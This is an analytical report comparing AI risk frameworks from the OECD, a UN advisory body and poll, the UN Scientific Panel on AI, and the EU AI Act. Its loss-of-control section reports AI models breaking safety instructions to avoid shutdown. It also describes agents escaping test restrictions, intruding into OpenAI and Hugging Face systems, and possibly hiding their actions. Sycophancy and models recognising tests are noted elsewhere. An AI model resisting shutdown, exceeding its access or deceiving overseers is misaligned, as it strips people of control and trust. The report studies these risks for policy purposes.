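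The OECD's ten priority risks have no heading for biological and chemical weapons, job losses or environmental damage. Yet the seventh of its ten policy priorities is to prepare workers for disruption by AI, and OECD staff add that policymakers could think more about futures in which AI displaces enough labour to change wages and employment fundamentally. The expert group prioritised risks and policies separately, which may explain why preparing workers is on the policy list when job losses are not on the risk list.

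The ranking's time frame is unclear. The group's task was to consider the future, and its members agreed in June 2024 to avoid present or very near-term matters. In the web post, however, the OECD calls the ten risks "present today".

### Sorting by vulnerability

The UN chose the 39 members of its High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence from over 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries and served for a year from 26 October 2023. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reflects a majority consensus, so individual members may disagree with parts of it.

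The members called a complete and permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and its uses change too fast. They proposed starting with the people who could be harmed. They argued that a heading such as "risk to safety" doesn't identify who is at risk, although the same system harms different people in different ways. Sorting by vulnerability helps policymakers focus on who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable in each case. The framework can also cover new technologies that threaten people's health or privacy without adding categories.

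The members use children as their example. A general heading like privacy would lead a regulator to general privacy rules, but starting with children led the members to more specific measures, such as assessing an AI system's effect on children, involving children in its design, and protecting a child's right to disengage from the technology.

The argument is also political. The members counted the countries that had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The members reasoned that if so few countries take part, the agenda could miss the concerns of people whom AI will affect anyway.

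The scheme sorts risks into four groups. The group for individuals covers dignity and agency, physical and mental health, life opportunities such as education, jobs and housing, and rights such as privacy and a fair trial. The politics and society group covers discrimination, effects on children and older people, security, democracy, information integrity, the rule of law, cultural diversity, social cohesion and values. The economic group covers power concentration, technological dependency, unequal opportunities, financial stability and intellectual property. It also lists both overuse and underuse of AI, so failing to adopt a useful technology counts as a risk. The environmental group has one entry, the excessive consumption of energy, water and materials.

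This scheme has no separate entry for surveillance. The members mention it under human dignity, and they put facial recognition under privacy, tracking in public places under freedom of movement, and predictive policing under the presumption of innocence. They put policing and border control directed at migrants in a different group, under international and national security. This helps a lawyer who wants to know which right has been infringed, but it makes it harder to judge how serious surveillance is overall.

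The list covers false information more fully, with an entry for information integrity. Trust, which the *International AI Safety Report* barely discusses, appears separately under both democracy and social cohesion. The members thought voluntary labelling of deepfakes by companies was a first step but too weak for harm on this scale. They wanted binding commitments, with safeguards so that nobody could use rapid content removal as a cover for censorship.

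Misuse barely exists as a category, because the scheme does not sort risks by intention. Terrorism and organised crime are listed as examples under security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems as an example under physical health. Cyberattacks do not appear in the box that sets out the scheme, where the nearest entry is the stability of critical infrastructure. Some entries overlap heavily, and "nudging" (steering people's choices) appears three times in the group for individuals alone.

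The members gave accountability as one reason for their approach, but the scheme names only those who might be harmed. A newer study, Saeri's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers both responsibility and vulnerability. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others think. According to the study's results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts place primary responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and consider users and the wider public the most vulnerable. The researchers conclude that incentives are misaligned, since those who could reduce the risks are not the ones most exposed to them. If they are right, a scheme based on vulnerability also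 needs to list who must act, or it will mostly identify people who can do little about the harm.

### The UN's poll

The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran the poll for the advisory body from 13 to 25 May 2024. It invited people from its own network and the advisory body's, including experts who had joined the body's workshops. It kept inviting more people while the poll was open, particularly from regions with little say in discussions of AI, and often on the recommendation of people who had already answered. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries.

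They rated, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), how concerned they were that each of 14 harms from AI "will become substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned, and half had become more worried over the previous three months. The table shows the six harms that worried the most respondents and the two that worried the fewest. "Western" here means the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. This group supplied 175 of the 348 respondents.

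| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western | Average, all others | Average, men | Average, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Inequalities from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.01 | 4.06 |
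| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 | 3.61 | 4.21 |
| State use that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.98 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 | 2.88 | 3.16 |

Information integrity ranked first, with 51 per cent of respondents very concerned about it, but it did not lead in every group. Respondents from outside the Western group rated armed conflict highest and information integrity third. Men also rated armed conflict highest, though only by 0.03 of a point. Inequality arising from the control of AI ranked second among both Western and non-Western respondents, a more consistent result than that for information integrity.

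Regions outside the West also differed from one another. Asia-Pacific respondents put information integrity first, as Western respondents did. Those from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean put armed conflict first, and the African average for it, 4.45, was the highest any region gave any harm. African respondents were also more worried than Asia-Pacific respondents about states using AI against individuals, with averages of 4.10 and 3.57.

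Non-Western respondents were more concerned than Western respondents about 12 of the 14 harms. One of the largest of these gaps was on unintended autonomous actions, the option that covers loss of control. Women were more concerned than men about all 14, most of all about human rights violations and discrimination. Technical experience made little difference to overall concern, which averaged 3.95 among people who had trained or developed AI and 4.00 among everyone else.

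The UN office also asked an open question about which people or groups might be harmed. Of the 188 respondents who gave a meaningful answer, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

### How the options and the sample shape the order

Nearly three-quarters of the experts were concerned about the option on inequality, which the advisory body summarised as concern about "concentration of wealth and power in a few hands". In the poll, however, concentration was only the example attached to a broader phrase about unequal control and ownership. An expert who feared that poor countries would fall behind could choose the same answer as one who feared the size of a few American companies. The OECD lists the two worries separately and ranks them fifth and tenth. So the 74 per cent can't be read as the share of experts worried about market concentration, and the OECD's concentration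 risk quite possibly ranks lower partly because it is narrower.

Wording has the opposite effect on the results for loss of control. "Misaligned objectives" came fourth for the OECD, whose example is an everyday, well-documented problem: a program that reviews job applications and repeats past discrimination. The UN office asked about "unintended autonomous actions", with loss of human control and deceptive behaviour by AI agents as examples, and listed discrimination as a separate option, about which 67 per cent were concerned. The OECD group was also thinking further ahead than 18 months. Given these differences in wording and time frame, experts with the same views could have produced both results.

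The survey's results depend partly on the 14 options it offered. UN staff derived these from the vulnerability scheme, but six of them describe who or what causes the harm, such as states, companies, criminals or malfunctioning systems, and the advisory body had argued against that kind of sorting. Cyberattacks were not a separate option, so a respondent could only have included them under malicious use by non-state actors, for which the examples were crime and terrorism. No option covered racing between developers, which the OECD ranks third.

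The results depend as much on who answered. The poll had 72 respondents from the United States, 16 from India and 14 from China. Outside the Western group, it had slightly more respondents from Africa (67) than from the Asia-Pacific (63), although the Asia-Pacific has several times Africa's population. Based on the regional averages, information integrity would have ranked narrowly first outside the West as well if the sample had included three Asia-Pacific respondents for every African. The advisory body also invited participants in its workshops to take the poll, and it had scheduled three workshops on peace and security but none specifically on cybersecurity. That may have helped armed conflict reach second place, though the published results can't confirm this.

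The UN office recruited respondents through contacts and referrals, so they are not a random sample of the world's AI experts, and the usual margins of error don't apply. Gaps of a few hundredths of a point mean very little. A gap as large as the one between information integrity (78 per cent) and unintended interactions among AI systems (38 per cent) is much harder to attribute to how respondents were recruited.

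### Concern and likelihood

A rating of concern combines how likely an expert thinks a harm is, how bad it would be, and how much they care about the people it would affect. One expert may give a 5 because of a small chance of a massacre by autonomous weapons, and another because fake news is almost certain to increase, so the rating can't be converted into a probability.

The UN's wording makes this harder still, because the question is about change. An expert who thought that mass surveillance was already pervasive and would stay at about the same level should, strictly, have given it a low score. A short horizon also lowers the scores of harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a few suppliers, and of harms that most people expect later.

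The OECD handled the priority of risks separately from their likelihood. While the expert group worked on its top ten, the OECD's foresight unit prepared a forecasting exercise with a company called Hypermind to estimate how likely the group's risks and benefits were. The OECD planned to compare the experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events who need not know much about AI. OECD staff called the exercise experimental because they had not used the method before.

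The 18 months covered by the UN survey ended in November 2025, which allows a rough check. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing the evidence up to about then, found that AI fraud was well documented but manipulation was not yet widespread. This doesn't prove the respondents wrong, because they were expressing concern rather than making a prediction, and their option included impersonation as well as disinformation. But the 78 per cent would have been wrong as a forecast of widespread political manipulation by late 2025.

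Rankings like these are still useful for deciding where to look first, especially for an organisation with a small staff. Asking a few hundred informed people is better than following the news. The breakdowns may be the most useful part. African and Latin American respondents gave their highest rating to military use of AI, a subject the Bletchley Declaration omits.

### Changes since 2024

In October 2026 the OECD's page for its report still described the same ten priority risks, but the expert group had moved on from ranking risks. For its second year, the co-chairs proposed narrower and deeper studies on subjects such as AI agents, invasive surveillance, and why members disagree about loss of control. After the June 2024 meeting, they and OECD staff also opened a public consultation on risk thresholds, the levels at which an advanced system should trigger extra precautions.

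The UN advisory body revised its scheme once, between its interim and final reports. It recommended that the UN set up an independent scientific panel to survey the capabilities and risks of AI every year, which would continue the assessment of risk after the body's mandate ended. The panel that followed did not keep the vulnerability scheme.

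## The UN Scientific Panel on AI: risks sorted by domain, and the case on information integrity

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 to carry out the yearly assessment that the advisory body had recommended. In July 2026, the panel published a preliminary report that sorts the effects of AI, both good and bad, by area of life (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

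### Forty members and a forbidden subject

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Two of the members are still American, and only China and Germany have as many. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. They review existing research and may not prescribe policy.

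The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report's 2026 edition several times, including on the evidence dilemma. When the panel and the report agree, their conclusions shouldn't be counted as two independent findings.

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its text in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The haste shows in places. For the same statistic on new kinds of jobs, the summary starts counting in 1945 and the chapter on the economy in 1940. Members don't have to endorse every point, and the co-chairs speak more bluntly than the text. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), co-chair Ressa called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too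 high on the present course. A fuller report is due for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

Resolution 79/325 restricts the panel to the non-military domain, so its members leave out military uses of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as far as it concerns the military. The weapons risk that remains is mostly what terrorists, criminals and other private actors might do. The restriction also excludes the use of AI in armed conflict, the second-greatest worry in the UN poll of 2024. A model that can find a flaw in a power grid's software is equally useful to an army and to a gang, but the panel can assess only the model and the gang's use of it.

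### Seven domains

The table gives the panel's seven domains with examples of the benefits and risks that its members discuss in each.

| Domain | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Models that reason, act and learn from the world around them | Fluent but false output; models that recognise when they are being tested |
| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | Earlier detection of disease, warnings of crop failure | Students who practise well and learn little; medical advice from general chatbots |
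| Economic implications | Higher productivity on well-defined tasks | Fewer jobs for young workers, income moving from labour to capital |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | Finding and repairing old software flaws | Cyberattacks, loss of control, use of energy and water |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Only general mentions | Manipulation, surveillance, concentrated power |
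| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Relief from loneliness, at least in the short term | Dependence on AI companions, sexual images of children, neglect of most languages |
| Management, governance and reliability | Open models that countries can adapt to local needs | Weak tests, rules whose effects nobody measures |

Pairing benefits with risks works best where one tool produces both, because separate lists would split up its effects. The panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students using an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and those using a tutoring system that gave hints did 127 per cent better. On a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the hints had reduced this harm for the other group.

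The panel says AI offers "significant opportunities" in the domain of human rights, information and democracy, but none of its key points there describes one.

Eight findings apply across the domains. Capabilities are growing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models. Both the resources that go into AI and the results are unevenly spread across countries and languages. The divide between countries is about influence over how AI develops as well as access to it. AI tools help only where skills, data and institutions are in place. AI agents need a different kind of oversight from systems that only produce text. AI can erode a society's shared sense of what is real. AI is changing human rights, including those of children. Most of these findings are about who has AI and who can check it, which the second edition of the International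 AI Safety Report had largely dropped.

### Misuse without a domain

One sentence of the panel's summary lists fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and the misuse of biotechnology as things AI might let inexperienced private actors carry out. The panel then places cyberattacks under security, disinformation under human rights and democracy, and sexual images of children under child safety. It does not assign fraud to any one domain. Fraud appears, for instance, in a passage on the global South, where safeguards designed elsewhere may not detect a scam that uses mobile money and a local language.

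Sorting risks by domain is an improvement for some readers. An official responsible for children finds abuse images listed with AI toys and companion chatbots, whether a criminal or a toy company caused the harm. The panel's figures show why the official might want these risks listed together. The panel cites an estimate that people have used AI to make sexualised fakes of 1.2 million children in 11 countries, and a count of more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed in 2025.

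The report is less useful to someone responsible for preventing misuse in general, because it doesn't compare one kind of misuse with another. Biological weapons get little more than a mention in a box on hacking and an entry in the list of open questions. There the panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for engineered pathogens, but it cites no study. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with AI did no better on the main measure than beginners without it, which is evidence against the panel's claim, at least for the models of mid-2025.

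The panel has more evidence on cyberattacks. Its main case is Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Both figures come from organisations that took part in the work, though repaired bugs are harder to exaggerate than test scores. Attackers could also use the model's ability to find flaws, so the benefit and the danger belong under one heading.

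### How fakes could wear away a shared reality

The panel's most detailed argument is about information integrity. It starts from the point that AI has made convincing text, images and sound cheap to produce, and that people find them increasingly hard to tell from the real thing. The panel expects this to have three effects.

Epistemic erosion is the gradual weakening of a society's ability to tell truth from falsehood. It can happen even if no single fake succeeds, because people who have learned that any recording might be false may stop trying to find out which ones are true.

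The liar's dividend is what a dishonest person gains from the existence of deepfakes. A politician recorded taking a bribe can call the real recording a fake, and some people will believe the denial. Software that detects fakes gives only limited help in that case, because finding no signs of forgery doesn't prove that a recording is real.

Synthetic consensus is AI-generated content that imitates broad public agreement where none exists. For example, AI could write objections to a new hospital from a thousand invented residents, each in a different style. Even if every claim in them is true, the objections mislead readers about how many people oppose the hospital.

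These terms describe a loss of public trust that the International AI Safety Report barely discusses. The panel has no measurements of how often people benefit from the liar's dividend or how much trust any country has lost.

The panel then turns from forged content to chatbots. Millions of people talk to them, and whoever configures a chatbot can use it to persuade users one at a time. According to the panel, recommendation algorithms make this worse by spreading polarising and emotional material to increase engagement. Chatbots also tend towards sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right, and the panel says this adds to the problem. Court cases allege that sycophantic chatbots contributed to suicides. The panel calls sycophancy a "systemic risk", a use of the term unrelated to its legal meaning in the EU's AI Act. In Bengio's scheme, sycophancy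 would be closer to a malfunction.

The panel concludes that governments should move from moderating content to regulating systems. It wants them to examine how a system targets people, what it amplifies and how its design steers behaviour, because rules about individual outputs will always lag behind AI systems that produce them in bulk. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and this conclusion comes close to doing so. The conclusion depends heavily on experiments in persuasion.

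### What the persuasion experiments measured

The panel reports that training a model after its initial development ("post-training") can make it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and that the right instructions ("prompts") "added another 27%". Both numbers come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The researchers told the models to persuade participants on one of 707 issues, using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average.

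The percentages are relative, and the differences look smaller in points. On a 100-point scale, a model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.34 points. When prompted to supply facts and evidence, it moved opinion by 10.60 points, an increase of 2.26 points, or 27 per cent. Prompting it to appeal to the listener's moral values moved opinion less than the plain instruction did.

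The 51 per cent figure probably comes from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues used records of 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn of a conversation, the small model wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising. The same method added only about 0.6 points on models from the leading companies.

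The panel overstates these results in two ways. Its use of "another" suggests that a developer could add the 27 per cent to the 51, but the two figures come from separate comparisons. The panel also concludes that "virtually anyone" could run such influence at scale, because tuning can make a small open model as persuasive as a frontier one. The small model did match a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, but a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people chose its replies. Training the small model to imitate successful conversations, the cheaper option, made no significant difference. A well-funded group could repeat the experiment, and someone may one day publish the tools, but for now "virtually anyone" goes too far.

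Giving models information about the person they were talking to added 0.43 points on average and always less than one point, which fits poorly with the panel's account of personalised manipulation. Making more claims worked better. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than ten otherwise, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

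Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may well run out of accurate ones. The panel adds that reviewers rated between 15 and 40 per cent of the claims from optimised models as likely misinformation, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. It credits these findings to an article by Lisa Argyle in *Science* and an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, both from 2025. Because these models were set up to persuade, the range isn't an error rate for chatbots in ordinary use.

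Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Training with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, equal in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5. This supports the panel's statement that persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", since people choose the training and write the prompts.

### AI against skilled persuaders

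A model that is more persuasive than a written leaflet may still be less persuasive than a good human advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with expert humans in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The preprint appeared in June 2026, and the panel doesn't cite it. The table covers the first two experiments, on ten British policy issues. Points are again out of 100, and the control group chatted about a non-political topic.

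| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, had about eight paid hours for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average effect.

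In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. This supports the panel's case because a regulator could in principle restrict the length and speed of an AI's replies without judging whether any statement is true. But such a limit would also make chatbots less useful, because their usefulness depends on long, fast, detailed answers.

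It also means the comparison favoured the AI. People speak several times faster than they type, so a canvasser on a doorstep can say far more than 54 words in a minute and a half, and can see the listener's face. Hackenburg and colleagues claim the AI's superiority only for written conversation.

### From the laboratory to an election

The last experiment in the 2026 preprint showed that AI can influence behaviour as well as opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. However, nobody was campaigning against the charity, whereas in an election the other side would also be trying to persuade voters, possibly with AI.

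The experiments also guaranteed an audience, because participants were paid to take part. Those in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges, but they would at least start the conversation. A party has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. If one voter in fifty does, and the chat moves each of them by ten points, average opinion across the electorate moves by a fifth of a point. In the one follow-up that Hackenburg and colleagues carried out in 2025, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month, which would leave less than a tenth of a point. People may also shift their view on a policy question without changing their vote.

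The panel cites a larger shift in opinion, of up to 25 points, for one persuasion-optimised model. That figure is the upper end of a range and applies to voters who started out opposed, who have the most room to move. In the 2025 experiments, leading models shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points on average.

These doubts apply less to a chatbot that people already use. By the panel's count, more than a billion people talk to conversational AI every week, some of them about politics. The company that runs such a service already has an audience. If it favoured one side, by choice or because a government forced it to, the arithmetic above would be very different. The largest danger suggested by these experiments therefore probably comes from whoever controls a popular chatbot, more than from a campaign that builds its own.

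### The elections of 2024

More than 70 countries, with about half the world's population, held or planned national elections in 2024. The panel cites the security company Recorded Future, which counted 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections during that period or had them planned for 2024. The count averages about two deepfakes per country over the year, which is not many, though it can only include those that somebody noticed. The panel doesn't say how many of the 82 were aimed at voters.

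It gives three cases, including the following two. In New Hampshire, voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in a primary election. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible, Steven Kramer, $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of all criminal charges. Shortly before an earlier parliamentary election in another country, fake audio of an opposition politician circulated.

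The Romanian case is the most serious and the hardest to interpret. In 2024 the country's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. The campaign group Global Witness had tested what TikTok showed users, and its test accounts reportedly received material supporting one candidate several times more often than material supporting a rival. TikTok disputed the findings. Legal arguments about the annulment continue, and TikTok's role is only one of the points in dispute.

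The tests concerned a recommendation algorithm, so even if Global Witness was right, they don't show that AI-generated content misled Romanian voters. The case therefore fits the panel's warning about platform amplification much better than its warning about deepfakes. It also shows that a court may annul an election without anyone establishing how many votes the interference changed.

The panel is inconsistent about how strong this evidence is. In its general findings it mentions "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes", but in its detailed account of the elections it writes that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent cases while others contest it. The second, more careful version is better, because the panel cites no estimate of the effect on the result in any of the three cases. The evidence supports a finding that people tried to use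 AI to interfere in elections, but leaves open whether they succeeded. This agrees with the International AI Safety Report's judgement that manipulation with AI is real but not yet widespread.

### Regulating systems instead of content

The persuasion experiments directly support the panel's case for regulating systems, even without proof that a deepfake has ever decided an election. Prompts, training and speed all changed how far people's views shifted, and developers decide all three before any message goes out. A regulator who checks messages one by one sees none of these decisions. Regulating systems also avoids some of the danger of censorship, which worried the UN's advisory body in 2024, because an official can limit how a platform targets people without declaring what is true.

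However, rules on AI systems reach only those who run them publicly. A propagandist with an open-weight model can write any prompt in private. The panel accepts elsewhere that developers of open-weight models have almost no means of preventing misuse, and that the means available to developers of closed models are currently insufficient. It is also unclear what a rule on persuasive design would prohibit, since the most effective technique in the experiments was to offer many facts, which a public health service would want its chatbot to do.

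There is also little evidence that the alternative works. The panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and admits that hardly anyone has measured their effect. It also cites an OECD assessment of 23 countries, which found that few yet had a national strategy against disinformation. Perhaps system rules would suit large platforms and popular chatbots, while stopping fraudsters and covert campaigns would still require police work and some content moderation.

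### Concentration as a political danger

The panel treats the concentration of AI in a few firms as an economic problem and, alongside epistemic erosion, as a threat to democracy. It reasons that because private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, choices about training data, safeguards and access are often made inside firms, where voters have no say. Companies with that much influence might also come to steer the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

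In countries without such firms, a government that relies on foreign models and data centres may have access to AI but lose control over its standards. Whoever provides the computing power could also threaten to withdraw it, a power the panel calls "coercive". The panel suggests that groups of countries may have to pool data, money and energy to develop their own AI.

In its strongest statement, the panel warns that concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". Its evidence for this is weaker than for anything it writes about persuasion. It supports the claim that concentrated computing power creates a risk of authoritarianism by citing *Technofascism*, an article by the philosopher and panel member Mark Coeckelbergh, and *Technofeudalism* by the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Both are works of political argument, and they may be right, but they do not provide the kind of evidence that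 supports the 27 per cent figure.

A study of 37 countries gives firmer support to a related worry, that governments can shape what language models say through the media they control. It found that models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, possibly because governments there fill the training data with flattering text. Other differences between the countries might also explain the pattern, and the panel says only that media control "might" shape what models produce. If media control is the cause, a state can influence the answers of models it neither owns nor regulates, and breaking up the companies would not prevent it.

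### Gaps the panel admits

The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages collapse. The panel cannot predict how AI will affect jobs, and it doesn't know how much, or under what conditions, AI helps private actors make biological weapons. It also lacks standard measurements of AI's environmental impact, complete information on the global supply chain, and evidence on whether governance works.

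The seventh gap concerns how AI's effects on individuals relate to its effects on society, which is central to the argument about information. The panel writes that the path from one person's dealings with AI to outcomes such as epistemic erosion "remains poorly understood", because the evidence consists of snapshots. Yet in its chapter on democracy, the panel states without reservation that epistemic erosion, the liar's dividend and synthetic consensus "corrode" the shared reality that democracy needs. The experiments show that a conversation can change a person's opinion, but nobody has worked out how many such changes it takes to cause epistemic erosion across a society.

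The evidence is also limited because most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Both persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, are about British issues. These results may not hold in countries where people rely on a single messaging app for news or trust the authorities less.

### Loss of control after the summer of 2026

In July the panel classed loss of control under the security domain, as one of several alignment risks (ways AI can depart from human goals) that also included bias and sycophancy. It warned that the risk grows as agents gain autonomy and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Its most specific evidence on loss of control came from laboratories, where models had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

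The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief is about an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no person directing the individual steps. On its web page for the brief, the panel calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one possible route to loss of control. The brief's sources include the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

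The brief changes how the panel reasons about the risk. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says that all three came together that summer in a real system outside a laboratory, and that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals.

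This classification sorts risks by cause, as the International AI Safety Report does, instead of by domain. That suits the problem better, because an agent that breaks out of a test could do harm in a bank, a hospital or a power grid, and so doesn't belong to any one domain. Each of the three conditions also suggests its own remedy. Developers can change the training, withhold some abilities, or secure the agent's environment.

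The most important remedy depends on what caused the incident, and the panel offers two explanations. The default is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case the weak point would be the agent's surroundings and the solution would be fairly ordinary. The panel's more serious concern is that present training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would then only delay the problem, because a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. One incident can't settle which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

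The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It does not take that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable, and it notes that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones. In February, Bengio's other team had reported no confirmed case of loss of control and judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities for it. The agents of 2026 did not permanently escape human control either. But the panel now has a documented escape to study, and it has reached a conclusion for governments that it had only begun to develop in July. It concludes that oversight should cover the agent together with its tools and surroundings, and that a failure in one company can cross borders quickly enough to become a matter of collective security. The brief lists methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident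 reporting and independent scrutiny, as options but recommends none of them.

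## European Union: systemic risk as a legal threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, a company whose model is classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" takes on legal duties that its competitors may not have. The UN panel, by contrast, is not allowed to prescribe policy, and Bengio's team and the OECD's experts leave governments to decide what follows from their lists. Scientists can let their categories overlap and add a cross-reference, but a legal category needs a boundary that a regulator can check and a company can dispute. Legislators also have to decide who settles the dispute.

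### The definition and the compute threshold

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3 has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely "across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

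Regulators would struggle to apply those words directly to a new model, so legislators added a numerical threshold in Article 51. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would reach that total in under twelve days. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists the original threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such designations.

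According to EY (2025), a provider that notifies the Commission of a model can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model poses none despite its capabilities. The Commission then decides whether the argument holds.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find the AI Act confusing about when a model counts as posing systemic risk. Read alone, Article 51 seems to require only high-impact capabilities, so it would cover a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards. Article 3 also requires a risk. The paper concludes that regulators have to read the two articles together.

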